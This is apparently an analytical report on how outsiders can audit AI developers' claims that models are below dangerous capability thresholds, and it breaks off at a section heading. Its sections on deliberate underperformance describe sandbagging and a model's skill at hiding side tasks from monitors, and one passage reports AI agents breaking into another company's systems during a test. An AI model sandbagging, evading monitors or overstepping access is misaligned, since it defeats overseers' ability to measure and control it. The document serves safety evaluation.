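# Auditing AI developers' forecasts of dangerous capability thresholds

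## What developers claim about dangerous capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help a small group make a biological weapon. Developers set out these thresholds, and their response to each, in published policies called safety frameworks. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had published their own by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI.

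The developer that sets a threshold usually also judges whether its own model has crossed it and when a later model might. Outsiders see the developer's conclusions and some of the evidence. They are in a similar position to an auditor reading a company's accounts, where many of the figures are management's estimates, such as the value of a loan that the borrower may never repay. Auditors have developed ways to check such estimates even though they cannot know the true value either.

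Frameworks tie safeguards to abilities because nobody knows in advance when a given ability will arrive. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat programs; by early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and operate a computer. Anthropic (2026) calls its approach an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company introduces stricter safeguards. This depends on someone being able to tell when a model has exceeded that level. A developer that applied the strictest safeguards from the start would spend effort guarding against abilities its models lacked, and one that waited for visible harm would act too late. Anthropic also wanted its staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and it says the policy led it to build better filters against requests related to biological weapons.

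### Current thresholds at three developers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. The threshold for new weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model to do everything from design to release, but would have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. At both thresholds, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections. These include classifiers that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, controls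 on which users get exemptions, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. In it, the company commits not to deploy a model that crosses its thresholds until it has built safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI restated the Critical definition for cybersecurity in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026). A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human intervention. It is also Critical if, given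 only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that, at the time of the rewrite, OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. OpenAI had to work out much of that response in the summer of 2026, when such a model was already in training. In August, it said it would revise the framework again. Its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, arranges safeguards by stage, with containment during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

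Google DeepMind's policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version includes a level for automated AI research, which a model reaches if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers working on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Anthropic considers its threshold for the same danger crossed if models could replace its research staff or if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress.

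### What a developer can say about a threshold

The simplest claim is that a model is below the threshold today. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, did not cross a threshold it called AI R&D-4. Under its policy at the time, a model crossed that threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The same notice said that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, to avoid relying on its determination alone. OpenAI also made a below-threshold claim about GPT-5.6 Sol, which it assessed as High in cybersecurity rather than Critical.

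A developer's claim that a model is below a threshold soon goes out of date, because between assessments the developer trains the model further, connects it to new tools and learns to get more out of it. The claim is therefore of little use unless the developer also claims that the model will stay below the threshold until the next assessment. To allow for such changes, Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power spent on training with the efficiency of the algorithms (three times the power and three times the efficiency make nine times the effective compute). Roughly, the tests had to show that a model with six times the effective compute would still be safe.

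In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques could not give confident ones. The company thought the risk was minimal as long as abilities grew smoothly with scale. Its revised policy dropped the numerical buffer and called for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the results, with a full assessment at every fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months' worth of accumulated improvements. Under the current policy the claim about the interval is mostly implicit. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, intends each one to stay applicable for several months, and commits to publishing a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in the meantime.

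Threshold forecasts look further ahead, to models that do not exist yet. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI publicly described the safeguards, testing and outside expertise it was preparing. In August 2026, OpenAI cited this as an example of its framework working, and it probably was useful as an early warning. As OpenAI recounts it, however, the forecast was that its models were approaching the threshold, with no date for crossing it, so a crossing one month later or two years later would have fitted it. An outside reviewer would need a date or a probability to score such a forecast. Anthropic instead includes a forecast in the definition of its AI research threshold, counting a doubled pace of progress if it either observes one or expects one.

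Developers sometimes apply a threshold's safeguards as a precaution when the evidence does not settle whether a model has reached it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. The company moved work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools, began to monitor the model's reasoning wherever it acted as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not meet the new security requirements. Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, the first it had designated at that level. It released Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

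Anthropic has also used precautionary classification. It writes that it put the relevant safeguards in place when a model had clearly approached a threshold and the company remained unsure whether the model had passed it. Such a precaution is evidence about the developer's uncertainty and only weak evidence about the model, so anyone comparing forecasts with outcomes has to record precautions separately from crossings. Developers do not always make clear which they mean. In September, OpenAI referred to "the first model we treated as High capability in cybersecurity", deployed in February, and "treated as" could mean a precaution or a crossing.

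### Why these claims are estimates

Each definition above describes what would happen in the world if certain people, or the model itself, tried to do harm. Developers have to infer this from tests of something else.

Astra is a very favourable case for testing whether a model has reached a threshold, because a developer can try out cyberattacks on real software without hurting anyone. OpenAI began with ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. A perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI also worried that the model had met the material in training. It therefore built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and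 it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser, where it built a complete attack that ran commands on the host computer, and on a hardened operating system, where it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control. The threshold, however, refers to "many" critical systems and to attacks "of all severity levels". Going from a browser and an operating system to "many" requires a judgement, though it seems a sound one here.

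Biological thresholds are much harder to test. Testing Anthropic's threshold for new weapons directly would require a team to design and release one, and the threshold is measured against a world limited to 2023's AI, which no longer exists. Developers instead use scores on proxy tests to estimate the dangerous ability. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high, either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

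Low scores may also reflect how hard the testers tried to bring out a model's best performance. This work, called elicitation, covers prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It believed the risk that it had substantially underestimated capabilities was low.

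### Who decides, and what a wrong verdict costs

At Anthropic, internal specialists draft the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination". The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, normally learn of the decision afterwards. The policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. OpenAI based its August conclusion about Astra on its own evaluations and expert assessments, and said it would then work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on further tests.

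A verdict that is too high wastes money and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of the scale. The company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI took these steps partly in response to a separate incident, in which its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a cybersecurity test. But the possible threshold crossing alone put Astra's release date in doubt, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. Customers were affected too, because OpenAI at first limited Astra's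 advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers and warned that its safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work by defenders. If Astra had actually been well below the threshold, OpenAI and its customers would have put up with these delays and restrictions for very little benefit.

Developers can also slow down without determining that a model has crossed a threshold, and the commercial consequences can extend beyond a single model. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

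If the verdict is too low, the developer adds safeguards late or never. It sells the model with weaker filters, protects the weights with weaker security, and supervises its own staff's use of the model less closely. OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools only after the verdict of 7 August, so a mistaken verdict would have left some of that use unmonitored. Some of the harm would be permanent, since a company cannot recall stolen weights. Even a correct below-threshold verdict does not guarantee safety. At the time of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had not designated any model as Critical, and Astra was not involved.

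If a developer concludes that its model has crossed a threshold, it immediately bears most of the burden, while much of the harm from concluding otherwise would fall on other people, later and with some uncertainty. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic acknowledged that it had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed when crossing it would trigger very expensive measures or even a halt.

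### From safety levels to Risk Reports

That incentive was one reason for the largest change to any framework so far. Early versions of Anthropic's policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models grew more capable. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more. It also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement the required safeguards in time, though Williams and Freund point to an escape clause that applied if competitors did not take equivalent measures.

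Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, replaced most of this. Anthropic explained that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly approached thresholds, but the science of testing them was often not good enough to tell whether they had passed them, which Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity". One of the policy's original purposes was to use each crossing as evidence that other companies and governments should act, but Anthropic could not make a strong case to them when it was unsure itself. It also made the change because it saw little progress on federal regulation and thought that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels alone.

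Anthropic kept its thresholds in revised form but changed how it responds to them. It now asks for a strong argument that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, instead of a fixed list of controls for each future level. It presents this as an industry-wide recommendation that it cannot commit to following alone, and lists its own plans separately. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. Each Risk Report covers the evidence about the models' abilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also discuss in the report whether it believes any threshold has been crossed and why the benefits justify going ahead.

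Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because without the commitment to pause, Anthropic seemed more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They later viewed it more favourably because they thought an honest statement of constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep, but they noted that the new arrangements still rely largely on self-reporting. The change seems mixed for outside reviewers, because Risk Reports give them far more reasoning to examine than a bare verdict did, but the conclusions now automatically trigger much less action.

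In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the part on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, consists of eight numbered claims, some of which rest on further claims. For example, Anthropic argues that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice is "very unlikely". It also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, abilities might change suddenly with scale, or models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

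## The argument that a model is below a threshold, premise by premise

Developers publish test results alongside their claims that a model is below a threshold, but they seldom write out the argument that connects the two. The general form of that argument comes from work on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The nuclear and aviation industries used them long before AI developers did. *Safety Cases* (2024) defines an inability argument as one in which the developer claims that its AI systems are too weak to be dangerous even if anyone could download them and remove every restriction.

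To argue that a model is below a threshold, a red team (specialists who play the attacker) first lists ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. The team then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to manage to carry out those plans, trains the model on them and shows that it still fails. The developer also has to argue that the training brought out the model's real ability, that the model will keep failing while it is in use, and that the red team was about as inventive as real attackers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument, with separate evidence for each of several red lines.

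When *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* appeared in November 2024, developers relied mainly on inability arguments to show that their models could not cause a catastrophe. They can no longer use these arguments for some dangers. Anthropic now depends on safeguards for known biological weapons because it treats its newest models as able to help people make them, and OpenAI likewise depends on safeguards in cybersecurity because it released Astra at the Critical level. Anthropic still uses an inability argument for new biological weapons.

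Applied to a capability threshold, the argument has six premises:

1. The threshold's wording captures the dangerous ability.
2. A model with that ability would pass the proxy tests.
3. The testers got as much out of the model as a capable user could.
4. The model did not underperform deliberately, and the tests were sound.
5. The score is below the cut-off by a stated margin.
6. Nothing will close that margin before the next assessment.

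The argument holds only if all six premises are true. A reviewer who was 95% confident in each premise, and treated them as independent, would be about 74% confident in all six together. If a premise fails, the developer loses its reason for saying that the model is safe, though the failure does not show that the model is dangerous.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. At the time, its policy called for ASL-3 safeguards at a threshold similar to the current one for known weapons, but that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described seven kinds of evidence about biological weapons in the models' system card, the report a developer publishes on its tests of a new model.

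The most ambitious experiment was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with a model than without it. Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, 2.53 times the internet group's score. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

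| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Red-teaming by Deloitte | None; written expert opinion | Substantially more risk at some steps | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
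| Virology Capabilities Test (questions with images) | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | Viable designs for at least one pathogen that evade several screening methods | Not met | Not met |
| LAB-Bench (laboratory research questions) | Human level on all four parts | Met on three | Approaching it on three |

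Opus 4's result in the uplift trial was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company decided it was too close to the limit. After weighing the other tests, Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards and applied them as a precaution. It judged that Sonnet 4 did not need them, although both of Sonnet 4's virology scores fell in the middle zone where Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation. The trial participants had also used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the final one. Anthropic planned more tests but did not expect them to change the verdict.

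The precaution for Opus 4 seems sensible on this evidence. The verdict on Sonnet 4 looks less secure, and its effects lasted longer. In February 2026, Sonnet 4 was still the most capable model Anthropic ran with only the weaker ASL-2 protections.

### What the wording leaves out

Developers base the wording of a threshold on threat modelling, in which they work out who might attempt an attack, where such people usually fail, and which of those failures a model could prevent. A model can still be dangerous in a way that the wording excludes. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for new weapons, but also thought the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In February, Anthropic had explained its verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 by saying the model could not yet help such actors produce new weapons. By September,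 it was explaining its verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1, the next model in the series, by saying the model could not replace a scarce specialist.

Anthropic had revised the threshold by August, according to that month's Anthropic Risk Report. In one respect, the revision made the threshold easier to reach. In February the company was concerned with damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, whereas the current wording starts at events as bad as COVID-19. Still, a reviewer who saw only a series of "not crossed" verdicts would miss how much the models had changed between them.

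Anthropic can reply that any threshold must be set somewhere, and that it acted without waiting for a model to cross one. It restricted access to dual-use research biology, meaning research with both peaceful and harmful uses, for Mythos 5 and again for Mythos 5.1. This is a good reply as long as the company adds safeguards voluntarily. It is less reassuring about a future model for which the extra safeguards would be expensive.

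### From test scores to the laboratory

An inability argument needs tests that a dangerous model would pass. The tests can be easier than the real task, because a model that fails the easier version will not manage the real one. They weaken the argument if they require something an attacker could do without, or if they omit a whole route to harm. For example, the threshold that Anthropic applied to Opus 4 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the company's own tests covered only biological weapons. It relied on government bodies for the rest and did not publish their nuclear results.

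Developers defend their tests by pointing to how specialists built them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped write the Virology Capabilities Test so that its questions resemble practical laboratory problems and are hard to answer by searching the internet. Sceptics object that such tests don't measure manual skill or access to a laboratory. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) partly accepted this objection. They concluded that low scores are good evidence of low risk, but that high scores are very hard to interpret.

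The largest public experiment on the question supports them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models, including Claude Opus 4. The models ran without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants tried to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus without instructions or human help. These tasks simulate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

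Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also got further through most procedures. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

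So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The results still surprised specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records. Hong and colleagues report the forecast as 27% completion with AI and 12% without.

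The effect is much larger in computer-based tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and design problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. So computer-based tests seem to have considerably overstated the practical danger for novices using the models of mid-2025.

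### Getting the model's best performance

For Opus 4, Anthropic used versions without safeguards where available, supplied search and biology tools, and rewrote its prompts after studying failures. This was a lighter effort than training the model on the test tasks themselves, which *Safety Cases* had called for in 2024.

In June 2025, Zack Stein-Perlman collected examples of poor elicitation in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. Anthropic got 0.21 from one of its models on part of a set of AI research tasks, while METR, a research group that tests AI models, had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests and raised one set of scores from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised its own score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about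 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman picked these cases because they were bad, so they show how large the problem can get but not how common it is.

The number of attempts an evaluation should allow depends on whether a user could recognise a good answer. In a test of creative biology, Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average and 0.81 when graders counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic relied on the average because an attacker could not tell which answers were right. Using the average is reasonable in this test but would be wrong for much of cybersecurity, where an attacker can see whether an attack works.

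Developers can also answer that most users get less out of a model than professional testers do. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. This argument helps show that a model is below a threshold about novices, at least until novices improve or someone builds them better tools. It helps much less with a threshold about well-funded teams, who could hire people as skilled as the developer's testers.

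### Deliberate underperformance and faulty tests

A model might sandbag, or do badly on purpose, for example because it recognises a test of dangerous abilities and expects restrictions if it does well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the company's monitoring found no sandbagging. But it also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what its written reasoning shows and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. As models get better at hiding sandbagging, they would leave fewer signs of it for monitors to find, so finding none becomes weaker evidence that it didn't happen.

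The best reply to concerns about sandbagging is to compare test results with the model's performance in work where it has little reason to hold back. Anthropic saw similar scientific weaknesses in the ordinary version of Mythos 5.1 and in the version without safeguards that its red team used. In February, it had also cited Opus 4.6's continuity with earlier models as evidence against the kind of deception that would undermine its tests. Neither observation rules out sandbagging, but a model would have to hide its ability consistently across many settings to produce both.

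Mythos 5.1 has already underperformed in a more ordinary way, because the version without safeguards still occasionally refused biology tasks or did them badly. Anthropic suspected that these weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version. It thought the effect was too small to change its conclusion, but was modestly less confident in it as a result. The red team's findings were central to the verdict that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold for new weapons, so this flaw makes that verdict more likely to underestimate the model's capability.

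Tests can also have faults unrelated to the model. Anthropic acknowledges that the automatic grading of its DNA screening test may reject valid designs and pass designs that would not produce a working virus. After Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test in 2026, Claude Opus 5 went from slightly ahead of Mythos 5 (0.59 against 0.56) to slightly behind it (0.55 against 0.59). Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, which seems right, but then a margin of a few points on this test isn't meaningful either.

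### Cut-offs and margins

A score supports a below-threshold claim only if the cut-off is set at the right level. The upper cut-off in the Opus 4 uplift trial was five times the internet group's score, or a raw score 0.8 higher. The internet group scored 25%, so the first would have required 125%, as Ho and Berg pointed out, and the second 105%. No group could have reached either unless the scale ran above 100%. AI Lab Watch called the trial's thresholds "absurd". It said the same of the weapons-knowledge threshold, which required a model standing in for a novice with AI help to match or beat experts on 27 of 33 questions.

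Anthropic did not apply the cut-offs mechanically. The lower limit of 2.8 times was within reach, and the company acted before Opus 4 got there. This was the cautious choice, but it also meant that an outsider could not have predicted the verdict from the published numbers.

The cut-offs have also changed. In May 2025, a model reached the cut-off on the DNA screening test if it produced viable designs that evaded several screening methods for at least one pathogen. By September 2026, Anthropic set even its "low concern" level at success with all ten pathogens on at least one method. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of the ten. The scoring criteria differ between the two versions, so this result might not have met the 2025 cut-off. It also didn't affect Anthropic's conclusion in 2026, because the company already treated the model as able to help with known weapons. Anthropic doubts that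 the test is a meaningful proxy and plans to drop it, but a reviewer would still want an explanation for such a large change in the cut-off.

### Until the next assessment

The margin below a threshold can shrink quickly between rounds of testing. In Anthropic's previous round, Claude Sonnet 3.7 produced an uplift of 1.53 times, well below the limit of 2.8. In the next round, the uplift for Opus 4 was almost four-fifths of the way from 1.53 to the limit.

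Models can also become more dangerous without new training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that increasingly carry out some biological design work themselves, whereas a 2023 chatbot could only explain how to use the software. Outsiders may need months to build such tools around a model, so pre-release tests will not reflect them.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, gives a partial answer in a post for METR (2026). If a developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can tighten the safeguards when a later study finds more danger than expected. A few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. This does not apply to a model whose weights have been published or stolen.

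### What published reports let outsiders check

An outsider can assess the argument only as far as the developer reports it. In a review, Stein-Perlman mainly criticized companies for giving results and a verdict without explaining how the results led to the verdict. OpenAI's o3 model matched or substantially outperformed experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the other, yet OpenAI said only that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. It did not say what result would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind ruled out dangerous abilities in Gemini 2.5 Pro based on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but Opus 4 might not have been safe, so the comparison could not show that Sonnet 4 was.

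Ho and Berg reviewed eight companies in the same month and found that four had published nothing about testing for biological risk. Anthropic described ten biological tests for Opus 4, and they thought its precaution was largely justified because the evidence could not rule out the danger. They accepted that some secrecy protects the public, since a detailed rubric could help an attacker. That does not explain why Anthropic left out the range of possible scores in its uplift trial. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July and found that only Anthropic had reported such a trial.

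Several researchers have proposed standards for reporting. *Audit Cards* (2025) focuses on the evaluators, because most existing reports left out their backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), published in August, is a standard for reports on chemical and biological tests, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade a report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from the spring of 2025 and recommended more transparency where reporting was limited.

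By September 2026, Anthropic had addressed part of Stein-Perlman's complaint by publishing the scales its experts used to rate Mythos 5.1 and naming the weaknesses it considered disqualifying. STREAM would help an outsider check the tests in that report, but the conclusion depended mostly on experts' opinions of the model.

### When every model passes

This shift happened because an inability argument depends on the model failing tests. If every dangerous model would pass a test, a model that fails it is not dangerous. A pass does not prove that a model is dangerous, and once harmless and dangerous models both pass nearly every time, it should hardly change a reviewer's mind. Developers used to find that their models did worse than experts on these tests. In early 2025 models began to beat the experts, and METR notes that many tests could then no longer give a clear "no".

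Mythos 5.1 exceeded the 80% mark on both virology tasks (81% and 87%) and scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 0.221. It also passed Anthropic's marks on two newer tests, both using unpublished data. On one, which tested predicting and designing RNA sequences, it matched the best of 57 participants from the US labour market. Anthropic now calls such marks "benchmarks of notable capability", and exceeding them does not by itself mean that a model has crossed the threshold. The company considers these tests necessary but insufficient for a verdict.

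For the rest of the case, experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights that few experts in the world could offer. No expert gave it a 4, and the median rating among the biologists was 2. Two of the three chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Reviewers found that it rarely had new ideas, presented plans too optimistically until someone challenged it, and made errors that only a specialist would catch. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the scarce experts a new weapon would depend on.

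One exercise gave some evidence against the verdict that the model is below the threshold. Five biologists, each working with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who rated the task thought it would have been impossible without the model. The exercise does not overturn the verdict, because it involved very few people and ordinary specialists are a lower standard than world-leading ones. But no other published evidence comes as close to testing whether a model can make up for missing expertise, which is the question in the threshold.

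Judgements like these may well be right, and Anthropic's probably is. But they are harder to check than a score, because an outsider cannot rerun an expert's impression and another panel might have reacted differently. The same problem now applies to Anthropic's AI research threshold, because the company has come to rely mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model.

Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that developers run on every model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as creating a leading biology test, and he thinks a shortage of people able to run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial also gave later researchers a baseline for what novices can do unaided. Trials with teams of experts working on new designs would be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success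 in original research is hard to define. Until someone runs them, developers will have to rely largely on judgement to decide whether a model has reached the threshold for new weapons.

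## How financial auditors check estimates, and what carries over

An insurer's reserve for unpaid claims is a typical accounting estimate. On 31 December, a car insurer owes money for accidents that have already happened, but some drivers have not reported theirs yet and some injury claims will take years to settle. To produce a figure for its accounts, the insurer starts from the claims it knows about, makes assumptions about how many more will arrive and what repairs, treatment and court awards will cost, and records the total as a reserve of, say, $100 million.

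Managers have a reason to understate the reserve, because every dollar they leave out adds a dollar to the year's profit before tax. If they are $5 million short of a profit target, they can reach it by assuming slightly cheaper repairs, and several years may pass before anyone can show that they were wrong. They may do this without noticing. In a very good year, they may instead set the reserve too high and release the surplus when profits are weaker.

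The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issued its current standard for checking accounting estimates, ISA 540 (Revised), in October 2018. National bodies adopt it, and the *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)*, from the Philippines' Auditing and Assurance Standards Council (AASC), reproduces the full text. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2501*, which the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) adopted in December 2018. Under both standards, the auditor decides whether an estimate is reasonable given the accounting rules that apply to the company.

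### Three ways to test an estimate

An auditor can examine how the company arrived at its number. Under AS 2501, this means testing the method, the data and the significant assumptions. At the insurer, the auditor would check that the claims records are complete, ask why if the calculation has changed since last year, and examine most closely assumptions such as future repair costs. An assumption needs this scrutiny if a small change in it moves the result a lot, if managers could easily manipulate it, or if it rests on a figure nobody can observe.

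The auditor must judge the assumptions together as well as individually, since five slightly optimistic assumptions can produce a very optimistic reserve. The assumptions should also be consistent with those the company uses elsewhere. An insurer that expects 8% repair inflation when it sets its prices would struggle to defend 3% in its reserve. Some assumptions depend on the company's own plans, such as settling claims faster. For these, the auditor considers whether the company has carried out its stated plans in the past and whether it has the money and legal freedom to carry out the current one.

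The auditor can also build an independent estimate, using some or all of their own methods, data and assumptions. The result can be a range, as long as it contains only outcomes that the evidence supports. Suppose the auditor's range for the reserve runs from $104 million to $116 million. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, a companion standard on evaluating results, the auditor treats the $4 million between the company's $100 million and the nearest end of the range as a misstatement. If the company had recorded $105 million, there would ordinarily be no misstatement, even if the evidence best supported $110 million. An auditor can also independently estimate a single assumption, such as repair inflation, which takes much less work than re-estimating the whole reserve.

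Finally, the auditor can use events after the date of the estimate. If the insurer settles a large injury claim in February, the auditor can compare the payment with the amount reserved for it in December. Such evidence can be enough by itself. ISA 540 gives the example of a company that sells its entire stock of a discontinued product shortly after the year ends, which shows what the stock was worth. But the event has to reflect conditions on the date of the estimate. If a court ruling in February doubles the usual award, the higher payments are poor evidence that the December reserve was careless. When injury claims take years to settle, the auditor has to sign the audit report long before most of the outcomes are known.

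Auditors may combine the three approaches. Testing a company's process may be enough if its earlier estimates proved accurate, but an independent estimate becomes more attractive if they did not or if the company's controls are poor. In either case, ISA 540 forbids auditors to design their work to favour evidence that supports the company.

### The rule on hindsight

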